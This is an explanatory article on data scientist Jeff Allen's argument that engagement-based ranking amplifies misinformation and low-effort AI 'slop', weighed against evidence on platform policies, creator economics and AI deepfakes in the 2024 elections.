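# Jeff Allen on generative AI, social platforms and the information ecosystem

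## Jeff Allen's background and his account of engagement ranking

Jeff Allen is a data scientist who worked on platform safety at Facebook and Instagram and then co-founded the Integrity Institute, a think tank whose members do or once did similar work inside social media companies. He focuses on how platforms shape public information by deciding what gets seen, and he came to generative AI through that interest. In the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' 2023 interview *Navigating Data Integrity and Digital Policy*, he treated AI mainly as a question about platforms, above all whether they would reward what is now called AI slop (low-effort content mass-produced with generative AI) with high rankings and traffic. He based this worry on an account of ranking that he had developed before such content was common.

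Allen started as a physics researcher at New York University and moved into data science in 2013. His first data science job was at About.com, an online publisher, which asked him to reverse-engineer Google's search algorithm. According to the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, the job showed him how platforms create incentives for entire industries. In 2016 he joined Facebook, where he worked on local search and later on the integrity team, in the years when the company was dealing with scandals over covert campaigning by Russia's Internet Research Agency and the harvesting of user data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He then moved to Instagram's integrity team and left at the end of 2019.

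Integrity work, also called trust and safety, aims to reduce harm from inside a platform through product design, ranking and enforcement. It covers problems such as spam, hoaxes, harassment, child safety and covert influence campaigns. Allen left with the idea of an "open-source" integrity team that would serve the public instead of one company. The idea developed after he met Sahar Massachi, a software engineer and data scientist, in early 2021, and the two founded the Integrity Institute. Allen leads its research. Its *About Us* page lists foundations, philanthropic funders and individuals as supporters, so it does not depend on technology companies for money.

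### How a ranked feed works

*Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* (Massachi, 2022) describes a design that all the social platforms share. The system first gathers an inventory of posts it could show a given user, including posts from accounts the user does not follow. It then collects features, which are facts about the post and the user, such as whether the user has liked the author's posts before or whether similar people liked this post. Machine-learning models use the features to estimate the probability of each action the user might take. Finally, the system combines the probabilities into a single score, applies any business rules the company has, and sorts the posts by the result.

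In its simplest form the combination is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

P(like) is the predicted chance that this user will like this post, and the company picks the weights w. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by this kind of score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10. A town posts its timetable for road repairs, and the models predict a 10% chance that a user will like it, a 1% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a share. The score is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25. Somebody else posts an angry rumour that the mayor has stolen the road money, with predicted chances of 6%, 5% and 3%. Its score is 0.06 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.61. The rumour ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it, and no part of the score measures whether it is true.

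A company can add such terms. Massachi notes that models can also estimate whether a post is harmful or of high quality, and Google's search engine relies on such quality signals. But Allen's review of what the big social platforms had disclosed, *Social Media and the Spread of Harmful Content* (2022), found that predicted engagement was central to ranking on nearly all of them. Facebook predicted likes, reactions, comments and reshares, while TikTok predicted likes, comments, plays and long watches. YouTube used clicks and watch time, and was the only platform on his list that also used surveys.

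### The engagement problem

Allen's argument starts from a chart that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published in 2018. It shows engagement rising as content gets closer to the line where the rules forbid it. Zuckerberg wrote that this holds wherever the company draws the line, and that people engage more with content near the line "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like" it. Allen gives a few examples of how content approaches the line, including a progression from a verbal argument to some violence to graphic violence, and another from exaggeration to misinformation to harmful misinformation.

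A model that predicts engagement well will reproduce the curve, so posts near the line get higher predicted engagement, and ranking by that prediction lifts them. Allen redraws the chart with predicted engagement along the bottom and the percentage of harmful content up the side, because nobody can measure "nearness" to a rule but a platform can count how much of its high-scoring content is harmful. He expects the new curve to rise, with harmful content tending to "float to the top". Its shape is still a prediction, though he points out that any platform could publish the real curve. From public data, he could report in 2022 that 12% of Facebook's most viewed content broke the rules or came from accounts that did, and that a Covid conspiracy theory, seen by 22 million people, was the fourth most viewed link.

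He thinks the taste for such material predates social media, citing television news that leads with bloodshed, tabloids by the supermarket checkout, and drivers who slow down to look at a crash. Social media also connects people to bad actors, covers a far wider range of subjects, and has little or no human editing. The platform records what each user engages with and uses that record to choose what to show next, so someone who lingers on borderline posts gets more of them.

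That loop makes averages misleading. At a US Senate hearing in 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that only 0.05% of views on Instagram were of self-harm images. Senators said that test accounts set up to like such images received plenty of them. Allen thinks both were right. If self-harm content makes up 5% of what 1% of users see, and everyone else sees none, its overall prevalence (the share of all views that are of harmful content) is 0.05%.

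Massachi uses the term "gravity well" to explain why simply banning bad posts doesn't work. A ban on one kind of behaviour leaves similar behaviour rewarded, so people look for ways around the ban, and those who find one earn a greater reward. He applies the same reasoning to employees. When a company rewards staff for changes that raise engagement, a change that lowers it is hard to launch, and colleagues may later undo it by accident. In Massachi's view, a company's top-line goals drive everything else in the system.

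### Two pieces of evidence from before generative AI

In 2019, about a year before the US presidential election, Allen wrote an internal Facebook report on "troll farms", groups in Kosovo and Macedonia that ran large networks of pages for American audiences. *MIT Technology Review* obtained the report and published it in September 2021. The pages together reached 140 million US users a month (Salon, *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month*, 2021). The 15 most popular pages for Christian Americans all belonged to the farms, as did 10 of the 15 most popular for Black Americans, including the largest, and 4 of the 12 most popular for Native Americans. In a passage Salon quotes, Allen complained that the loudest voices addressing Black Americans on Facebook belonged to "a handful of bad actors" who, judging by how they produced their material, had never dealt with a Black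 American.

(A later article in the same magazine, Hao's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021), puts the reach at "nearly half a million Americans". That cannot be squared with 140 million a month, and is probably a slip for nearly half of all Americans.)

The most important figure for the ranking argument is that 75% of the users who saw the farms' content had never followed any of the pages. Hao attributes this to Facebook's recommendation system, which pushed the posts into their feeds. Friends' reshares can also show a post to people who do not follow its author, so the 75% does not measure the effect of the ranking formula alone.

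Facebook objected to the label. David Agranovich, who directed its work against covert campaigns, said the pages belonged to "financially motivated spammers" and that lumping them together with influence operations helped nobody. He may well have been right about their motive, though Allen saw signs of contact between the farms and the Internet Research Agency. If anything, spammers illustrate Allen's case better than influence operations, because they had no interest in American politics and still found out what the feed rewarded and supplied it. Hao describes how such operations usually post about celebrities and animals but drift towards outrage during political turmoil, because it then gets more engagement. Allen's report also found that at one point as many as 60% of the web domains in Instant Articles, a Facebook programme that shared advertising revenue with publishers, used the farms'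 spammy writing tactics. Allen was bound by a nondisclosure agreement and did not comment on the report.

The second piece of evidence comes from outside the companies. In autumn 2022, ahead of the US midterm elections, the Institute began publishing what Allen, in *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard*, calls the Misinformation Amplification Factor:

factor = engagement on a false post ÷ average engagement on the same author's earlier posts

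Fact-checkers in an international network identified the false posts. The baseline was the author's engagement over the previous two weeks, or over the previous 15 posts if the author had posted little. An account that usually gets 200 likes and gets 2,000 for a false post has a factor of 10. Allen averaged the logarithms of the factors for each platform, which keeps a few very large factors from dominating the result. The September sample included almost 600 posts, according to MediaPost's *TikTok And Twitter Amplify Most Misinformation, Report Finds*.

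| Platform | What counts as engagement | Average factor | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | likes, comments | 2.9 | 2.4–3.5 |
| Facebook | reactions, comments, shares | 4.2 | 3.5–5.0 |
| YouTube | views | 6.1 | 3.3–12 |
| TikTok | views | 29 | 9.5–91 |
| Twitter | favourites, replies, retweets | 35 | 25–51 |

Allen attributes the differences between platforms to their design. Twitter users could retweet with a tap and a confirmation, and most TikTok views came from recommendations, while most of what Instagram users saw came from accounts they followed. Facebook video, which depended heavily on recommendations, had an amplification factor of 14, compared with 4.2 for Facebook as a whole. In *Misinformation Amplification Analysis in the US Midterm Elections*, Allen reports lower factors for false claims about voting and election integrity, at 3.0 on Facebook, 2.0 on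 Instagram and 6.6 on Twitter, though they were still above one everywhere. The weekly averages barely changed in two months, which Allen took as a sign that the companies had probably not switched on any break-glass measures (temporary changes kept for emergencies) that had much effect.

These numbers are subject to selection bias, because fact-checkers are more likely to notice a post that has already spread, and a widely spread post will nearly always beat its author's average, whether it is true or false. Allen acknowledges this. He checked that his findings held for the less prominent copies of a claim that fact-checkers find once they are looking, and he asks readers to treat the factor as the extra distribution one can expect from "a well crafted lie", not as the boost every falsehood gets. But he gives no matching factor for accurate posts that fact-checkers investigated, which would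 be the useful comparison. The gap between Twitter and Facebook is better supported, since it remained when he restricted the data to claims that appeared on both. The measure is therefore decent evidence that platform design affects how far a falsehood spreads, but weaker evidence that posts get extra distribution because they are false.

### Do people simply get what they want?

An obvious objection is that clicks, comments and shares are choices, so a platform that follows them gives people what they want. Tom Cunningham, a founding fellow of Allen's own Institute, makes a careful version of this argument in his essay *Ranking by Engagement*. He reports that when platforms compare ranked feeds with unranked ones, users of the ranked feeds consistently spend more time and return at substantially higher rates. He then separates two kinds of content that Allen's curve puts together. Clickbait,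 scams and misleading headlines draw engagement but leave users with a poor experience, and platforms have found that they retain more people when they also filter for quality. Hate speech, nudity and partisan abuse, however, tend to keep users, and when platforms asked people directly, many expressed fairly positive attitudes towards such content. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's remark that people say afterwards they dislike what they engaged with.

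For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. They answered questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions, any hostility to the other political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like the one they were rating.

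The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological list). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Milli and colleagues found that readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 when the tweets were political.

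So the reply barely holds for the feed as a whole and fails for politics, which Allen cares about most. The effects are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. The study measured anger and hostility but not accuracy, so it supports Allen's view of what engagement ranking favours but is not direct evidence about falsehood.

Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem either. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from the tweets its user said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. But most of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and hostility towards that side barely changed. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found that changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents.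 That makes it harder to blame the feed for polarisation. It matters less for Allen's account of the troll farms, which is about the incentives of the people who produce posts, because changing the feed for some users does not change those incentives.

A more recent trial suggests that a platform can show less of this material without its users enjoying it less. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month comparison of three feeds, covering roughly 20 million posts. One feed was based on engagement, one was chronological, and the third ranked very frequent posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive exchanges more likely. The third feed cut exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

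## How cheap AI content gains reach and displaces original work

In his October 2023 interview with the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, Allen warned of a "death spiral" for online publishing. He said outlets that do original reporting and research will struggle if platforms reward low-effort AI content with high rankings, views and traffic.

Allen did not explain why the decline would be a spiral, but the reason follows fairly naturally from his account of engagement ranking. AI makes posts cheaper to produce, so people produce more of them, and recommendation systems spread whichever ones draw reactions. The attention earns money, which pays for more posts. People who do slower, more expensive work lose reach and then income, and when they give up, cheap material fills more of the feed. The warning is conditional, since platforms decide what they reward. It also covers only rankings,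 views and traffic, not the money that platforms pay creators directly, which others have since documented.

Allen was less pessimistic about the content itself. In Bloomberg's *Maybe AI Slop Is Killing the Internet, After All* (2025), he said that real events and jokes people think up form "a predefined pool of content", and that "AI enlarges that pool". A ranking system then has more to choose from, and some of it will be cuter or stranger than anything real. He worried about the quantity, comparing slop to an algae bloom that can "suffocate the life you would want to have in a healthy ecosystem".

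### Why a lower cost changes so much

Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, told NPR that the makers of slop are trying to "win the algorithmic lottery" (Michigan Public (2025) carried the interview). An invented example shows what happens when the tickets get cheaper. Suppose a spam post has a 0.5% chance of going viral and earning $1,000, and otherwise earns nothing:

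expected payout = 0.005 × $1,000 = $5

If the post costs $20 to make, the spammer loses $15 on average, so the business isn't viable. If AI cuts the cost to 5 cents, the spammer gains $4.95 on average, even though the posts are no better than before and the ranking has not changed. A thousand such posts cost $50, and the chance that at least one goes viral is above 99%.

To remove the profit by demoting these posts, the platform must cut the expected payout from $5 to 5 cents. It would have to catch 99% of the posts before they earn anything, because catching 90% would still leave an average payout of 50 cents, ten times the cost.

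Original work can absorb a much smaller loss of reach. Say an article costs $500 to report and earns $600. If it loses 20% of its reach, and income falls in proportion, it earns $480 and the publisher loses $20. The same cut would still leave the spammer with a profit of $3.95 a post. A platform that demotes content clumsily can therefore put the publisher out of business while spam remains profitable.

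Payouts are often small. In *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) describe a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who posted an AI-generated video of a coup in France that never happened. It drew 12 million views on Facebook and earned him about €7. He then sold lessons in making AI videos for roughly €10 an hour. The platforms' payment programmes have long excluded countries like his, so creators there advise each other to open accounts that appear to be in Europe or North America. Payouts also depend on where the audience is. Reported YouTube advertising rates range from about $1 per 1,000 views in Pakistan to between $5 and $7 in the United States.

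### AI images on Facebook, 2023–2024

DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. They found the pages by searching for captions that many had copied, following links between pages, checking complaints from other users and watching what Facebook recommended. They identified AI images by mistakes, such as a statue with three hands, and by long runs of pictures in the style of a single generator.

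The median page had 81,000 followers, and the images together received hundreds of millions of exposures. One picture of a kitchen drew 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. An image of Jesus as a crab got 209,000 reactions. Few posts disclosed that they used AI, and many commenters seemed not to know, including some who congratulated AI-generated children on their paintings.

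Spam pages typically put a link to an ad-filled content farm in the first comment. Scam pages offered products that did not exist or tried to collect personal details. Fifty of the pages had changed their names, and some had been stolen. One had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. It gained about 300,000 more in the week after it was renamed "Life Nature".

These methods resemble those of the troll farms in Allen's 2019 report, with image generators added. After the generators became easily available, several existing pages posted more often and switched from clickbait links to AI images, as one would expect if cost had been limiting them. But the study has no comparison group, so the pages may have changed for other reasons.

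The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Facebook's recommendations helped spread AI images. Recommended posts from accounts users had no connection with rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, though these figures cover all content, not just AI-generated posts. DiResta and Goldstein's own feeds filled with AI images after they clicked on some, and two colleagues had seen such images before looking for any. They write that they "suspect" engagement ranking was responsible, and outsiders could hardly conclude more without seeing the ranking scores. Their sample also favours English-language pages and operators who left visible mistakes, so it cannot show what share of Facebook was AI-generated.

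Koebler reached a firmer conclusion from his own reporting. 404 Media's *Facebook's Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam*, published in March 2024, describes hundreds of pages that posted dozens of times a day and were "being rewarded by Facebook's recommendation algorithm". Some had at first seemed to be run only to gain followers, but later began sending those followers to sites covered in advertisements.

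### When platforms paid for it

The spam pages in the 2024 study made their money mainly outside Facebook. Platforms also paid creators directly based on how their posts performed. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported in 2025 that Meta's bonus programme had paid people in India and the Philippines for AI-generated content. The site put TikTok's rate at 2 to 4 cents per 1,000 views, without citing a source. At that rate, a million views would earn $20 to $40, which is little for a video that takes a week to make but adequate for one that takes five minutes.

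Meta replied, according to PPC Land, that it encourages creators to use AI for high-quality content and acts against inauthentic engagement "whether they use AI or not". The reply doesn't address the case Allen worries about, in which real people react to posts that took little effort to make.

Koebler's investigations, which Weedon and colleagues summarise, found that most slop makers want money and have little interest in deceiving anyone about politics. Many learn the trade from cheap online courses. (Koebler and DiResta both contributed to that report, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work.)

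Facebook has since replaced the bonus scheme. Fortune (2025) reported in March that a single Content Monetization programme would absorb the Performance bonus and two advertising schemes over the following year. Facebook was competing hard for creators at the time and had offered $5,000 in January 2025 to people with a following on other platforms.

### How much slop there is in 2026

Most of the large figures in circulation measure supply. 凤凰网科技's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report, says that YouTube removed 130,000 low-quality channels in six months and that Spotify deleted 75 million spam tracks in a year. The French music service Deezer said in spring 2026 that AI-generated tracks made up nearly half of those it receives each day. None of these figures measures the share of views or listening, which Allen's argument depends on, and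 even half of all new tracks could account for a tiny fraction of what people hear.

Better evidence comes from what platforms recommend. In a February 2026 investigation cited by Weedon and colleagues, the *New York Times* analysed more than 1,000 short YouTube videos recommended to young children and found that the algorithm heavily promoted AI-generated ones. Small children rarely type searches, so they see what autoplay gives them. One channel aimed at them posted up to 50 new videos a day. But children's video may well be the worst case, and Weedon and colleagues also note early research suggesting that AI content is less dominant in some sectors than public debate implies.

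French news offers the closest match to Allen's fear for publishing. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach identified more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French, run by specialists in search rankings who target Google Discover, the personalised feed on Google's mobile app. The feed showed invented stories to millions of people, including one that French banknotes were about to be abolished. In 2023 Allen had asked whether Google would penalise publishers who relied on AI. In these cases Google was paying them through its own advertising system, and some operators could earn thousands of euros a day.

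### What the platforms have done

YouTube has responded to mass-produced AI content mainly by withholding advertising income. It already denied this income to repetitive, mass-produced channels, and in July 2025 it renamed that rule "inauthentic content". Its examples of violations include AI-generated content made from generic templates without the creator's own insight or perspective, and a violation can cost the whole channel its income. AFP's *Online platforms offer filtering to fight AI slop* (2026) reported that by January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, was publicly acknowledging concern about slop.

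YouTube has also closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and begun testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). New guidance in July 2026 listed three kinds of video that cannot earn money: generic or repetitive ones, "unsatisfying or off-putting" ones, and those in which an AI persona poses as an expert on subjects such as health or finance. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) stresses that the underlying rules had not changed.

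Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that YouTube began excluding fully AI-made tracks from its payouts from music subscriptions in December 2026. The headline is broader than YouTube's quoted announcement, which does not cover songs made partly with AI or other kinds of income.

Meta has concentrated on discouraging copied content. In July 2025 it said it would deny payments to producers of "spammy content", which Tubefilter's *The fight against "unoriginal" content (including AI slop) is coming to Facebook* (2025) took to include repetitive AI videos. In *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026), Meta promises original creators more reach and money, and unoriginal posts less reach. Meta says that, as a result, views of original Reels, its short videos, doubled, as did the time people spent watching them. MediaPost's *Meta Defines 'Original' Content,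 Tests Protection Tools* repeats the company's figure. This approach is weak against newly generated images, such as a picture of a crab Jesus, because they don't copy anyone's post. Meta has also launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated video, so it is not really trying to keep such content out.

Other companies have done more to limit the reach of AI content. According to Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, in summer 2026 LinkedIn added a button for reporting posts that seem like AI slop, and Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. Pinterest has introduced filters for AI content. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand slop, argues, however, that feeds still leave much of the sorting to users, because liking or sharing an AI post prompts the algorithm to show more.

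The effect of these measures depends on how a spammer makes money. If a channel relies entirely on YouTube payments and YouTube catches it, ending those payments removes its whole profit. This does much less to someone who uses free reach to sell courses, run scams or send people to an advertising site, and Snapchat's rule is better suited to those cases. Mistakes also do harm, and human creators who never show their faces on camera told Constantin that YouTube's campaign was penalising them too.

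### Are original makers losing their audience?

Allen's prediction of harm depends on platforms rewarding low-effort AI content. They clearly did so in some places between 2023 and 2025, and have been partly reversing this since. It is much harder to establish whether the harm followed.

The French Whisperer, who has made history videos on YouTube for years, reported that views fell by about 60% over a year and blamed AI-generated competitors. Pete Kelly of the channel History Time complained that someone can now do in a day what used to take six months, and do it inaccurately. One of the AI-made channels had 2.3 million views for a video about how medieval peasants survived cold nights. But a creator can lose views for many reasons, including a change in ranking or in taste, and a self-reported fall at one channel doesn't show which was responsible. Weedon and colleagues list what slop displaces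 as one of the open questions. Answering it would require comparing feeds with and without slop, which only the platforms can readily do. Meta has also shut down CrowdTangle, the tool DiResta and Goldstein used to track pages.

News publishers have reported steep falls in traffic and mainly blame AI, as Bloomberg notes, though Google disputes this. They are complaining partly about the AI-written summaries Google puts above its search results, because someone who reads the summary may never click through to the article. These summaries could deprive original publishers of readers even if slop never outranked their work.

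### What counts as slop, and who likes it

Researchers need to agree on what slop is to measure it well. Chantal Shaib and colleagues at Northeastern University asked professional editors to mark up AI-written news articles and answers to questions. The editors' judgments were subjective but consistently reflected the usefulness of the information, its accuracy and framing, and the quality of the writing. Existing automated tools could not reliably reproduce these judgments, which is a serious problem for a platform that receives 20 million videos a day.

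A platform also cannot simply remove everything made with AI. *Romero* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Daniel Romero, who studies social networks at the University of Michigan, as saying that users gain nothing from ordinary spam but can use generative AI for "genuinely valuable contributions". During the Venezuelan government's crackdown in 2024, for example, journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that no reporter had to appear on screen.

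Effort is also an imperfect test of whether AI content is slop. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old student in the Philippines, makes AI clips about a kitten and its father. He told NPR that each takes one or two hours and that he finds the work creative and fun. His clips would look like slop to many people, but they take much more work than the five-cent post.

Some viewers enjoy this material. "Italian Brainrot", a 2025 craze for absurd AI characters such as a ballerina with a cappuccino cup for a head, spread because people liked remixing it and understood the joke. Allen allows for this in his remark about the enlarged pool. Enjoyment is harder to count in slop's favour when it rests on a mistake, as when Facebook users praised a painting they wrongly believed a child had made. Even when viewers are not mistaken, their enjoyment does not answer the economic argument, because they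 can like the kitten videos and still miss the history channel when it closes.

### An internet without people

Bloomberg compares Allen's fears to the "dead internet theory", which became popular in 2021 after an anonymous forum post claimed that automated content had replaced nearly all human activity online. The post blamed a government conspiracy, but Allen's account does not depend on one. As the magazine paraphrases him, people can no longer earn enough from advertising to keep their websites running, and their posts cannot get through the AI-generated noise on social media. Without new human-made material, he says, "the internet kind of dies". He is forecasting where present trends could end, and he gives no date or probability.

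Filippo Menczer has studied social media bots at Indiana University for more than a decade. He once dismissed the theory and is now "very worried", but he does not expect that ending. He told Bloomberg that if a platform fills up with rubbish, "people will stop using it", and that technology companies will not let that happen.

Events since then have mostly supported his view. OpenAI's Sora app, which had a feed of only AI-generated video, peaked at about a million users and then fell below 500,000. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The clean-up on other platforms also looks like a response to annoyed users. But Weedon and colleagues observe that synthetic content seems to do well when mixed into feeds of human posts, where people may put up with a good deal of it before they leave. Menczer's reply is also more reassuring about platforms than about the people who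 make original work. A platform can recover once it cleans up its feed, but a publisher may have run out of money and closed by then.

A related worry is that AI systems will deteriorate as they train on a web full of AI output. The main evidence is a 2024 paper in *Nature*, cited by Weedon and colleagues, in which Shumailov and colleagues found that "indiscriminate" training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects. In this process, called model collapse, the "tails" of the original data, meaning its rare content, disappear. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes a certain village festival, and a model reproduces that proportion perfectly. If the next model trains on 1,000 documents written by the first, there is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the festival. In that case, the new model cannot learn about the festival, and neither can any model trained only on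 its output.

Adding human-written documents at each round could bring the festival back into the training data, so the result depends heavily on the use of generated data being "indiscriminate". Developers who select their training data carefully face different conditions from those in the experiment. Weedon and colleagues consider the theory well specified but say that how the process unfolds in deployed systems is largely unknown.

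## Deepfakes and distribution in the 2024 elections

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, and many commentators expected deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that pass as records of real people or events) to mislead voters on a large scale. Allen thought the bigger problem was the system that would distribute the fakes to voters, though he did not dismiss the danger of the fakes themselves.

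He made this case in June 2024 with Matt Motyl, who had also worked on election integrity as a data scientist at Meta. *We Worked On Election Integrity At Meta*, written days before the European Parliament elections, described a "perfect storm" of growing risks and declining safeguards. A network of pro-Kremlin pages was reaching millions of Europeans with political ads that Meta barely moderated. Meta had shut down tools that researchers and election observers relied on, and several platforms had cut their election teams. Russia and China were becoming more active. The list mentions deepfakes once, and none of the article's remedies is specific to AI.

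Allen and Motyl call ranking algorithms the "key driver of election disinformation", because platforms rank posts by engagement and people engage more with divisive and misleading ones. They also blame unverified accounts, which would let an intelligence operative in Macedonia pose as an American with extreme views. The example resembles the troll farms in Allen's 2019 report.

On this view, a deepfake competes for a place in the feed like any other post. A platform that stopped rewarding posts for drawing angry comments would limit the deepfake's reach without having to determine whether a person or a machine made it.

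### The break-glass measures of 2020

Allen and Motyl cite the 2020 US presidential election to show that platforms can do better. Under outside pressure and wary of repeating 2016, Facebook introduced emergency "break-glass" measures in the days around the vote. It changed its ranking to show users credible news sources instead of false posts that drew engagement. It also banned election lies and threats, and enforced the ban aggressively. Allen and Motyl conclude that Facebook "likely played a meaningful role in safeguarding the 2020 election". The company removed the measures shortly before the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, which people had organised partly on Facebook and other platforms.

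This is the authors' own judgement, and they give no figures to support it. Allen had left the company by then, so he did not see the measures from inside. The timing is suggestive, but the defeated president was telling his supporters that the election had been stolen, and many of them would have heard him whatever Facebook did with its feed. It would be easier to establish that the measures reduced the number of false posts people saw, which is a much smaller claim than that they protected an election.

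### Making a fake and getting it seen

Two months later, Motyl wrote a second article, *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, with Spencer Gurley. The Integrity Institute published it on its website, but Allen was not an author. The article compares making a deepfake to carving a misleading map into the wall of a remote cave. The carver may mean harm, but the map will have little impact until somebody finds a way to distribute it. Social media provides the distribution, and engagement ranking treats a harmful post the same regardless of who or what made it.

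They noted that the events that had most affected the US campaign so far were real, such as the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's poor debate performance. Trump had also falsely claimed that AI had inflated the size of Kamala Harris's crowds, which shows that a politician can exploit the fear of deepfakes without making one.

The two articles agree about engagement ranking and the damage done by laying off election staff. But Motyl and Gurley also write that alarmist predictions in the news seemed to have done more harm by then than anything people had made with the new AI tools. The June article doesn't make this comparison and treats deepfakes as a growing risk.

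The August argument also contains a tension. Its authors say that generating content "is not the key problem", yet they expect AI to cause massive growth in harmful content, which understaffed platforms will struggle to handle. If so, how easy it is to make a fake matters too. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, explains in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that someone who can produce endless slightly different versions of a post can expect a few to get past moderation.

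The two positions are easier to reconcile because different operators need different numbers of fakes. Commercial spammers rely on volume, so cheap production matters a great deal to them. A political operative who wanted one convincing recording of an opponent could usually afford to have it made even before generative AI existed.

### What researchers found in 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, checked this against actual cases. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined every entry in *WIRED* magazine's worldwide database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They judged whether each use was meant to deceive, then estimated what the deceptive material would have cost without AI.

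Half of the cases, 39 of 78, involved no deceptive intent. They included parodies, translated speeches and chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Without them, 35 of 74 political uses were deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that photo editors, video editors or voice actors could have produced similar content for no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

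The best-known American example was a robocall in January 2024, in which a clone of Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. The call went out by telephone, so better social media ranking would not have stopped it.

A database of 78 cases omits any that journalists did not notice, and it counts a parody the same as a fake that millions believed. Other researchers have estimated how much election misinformation involved AI. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) gives Meta's own figure, and *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence, collects several others.

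| Where | What researchers or fact-checkers counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms, major elections | fact-checked misinformation | under 1% |
| One fact-checking organisation | its 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | fact-checked content | 1.9% |
| United States | a catalogue of election misinformation | about 6% |

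Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and it counted fact-checkers' ratings, which do not show how many people saw each post. If, hypothetically, 5 of 1,000 false posts were AI-generated and each reached 100 times as many people as an ordinary false post, AI would account for 0.5% of the posts but a third of the views. Meta's count also misses AI content that fact-checkers failed to recognise as such, and it doesn't cover rival platforms. Clegg himself writes that fictitious videos about the US election, which American intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead.

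Still, the other counts are also low and come from people with no stake in Meta's reputation. In the weeks before the US vote, two of the main false stories were that immigrants were eating pets and that the federal disaster agency was mishandling hurricane relief. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the spread of either. Another researcher, Daniel Schiff, thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and reinforcing false impressions of candidates, effects that a count of fact-checks would not measure.

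Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording of the pro-European candidate seeming to commit electoral fraud went viral. The pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay consider the recording's effect unclear, because distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia could explain both why it spread and why he won. They argue that the evidence as a whole rules out strong, measurable effects on elections, but not subtler ones, and they want much better data.

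All this supports the view that AI was not the main problem in 2024, but it gives less support to Allen's claim that ranking was. False stories can also spread when politicians repeat them and news outlets cover those politicians. Simon and Altay quote the Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur, who said her country did not need AI for misinformation because "we have plenty coming from politicians".

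### Ranking or demand?

Both reviews offer a different explanation from Allen's. Kapoor and Narayanan think people look for information that fits their existing views, and that some of this information is false, so extra falsehoods mostly reach partisans who would have found others anyway. Poorly made fakes do well because people who already agree with a message do not inspect it closely.

Simon and Altay accept that a fake has no effect unless people see it, which is close to Motyl and Gurley's argument about the cave, but the two pairs differ over who sees it. In the research Simon and Altay review, most people encounter little false or inflammatory content, while a narrow fringe with strong motives seeks it out. Even material that reaches other voters may not change many minds. A review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections put the average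 effect on people's choice of candidate at zero.

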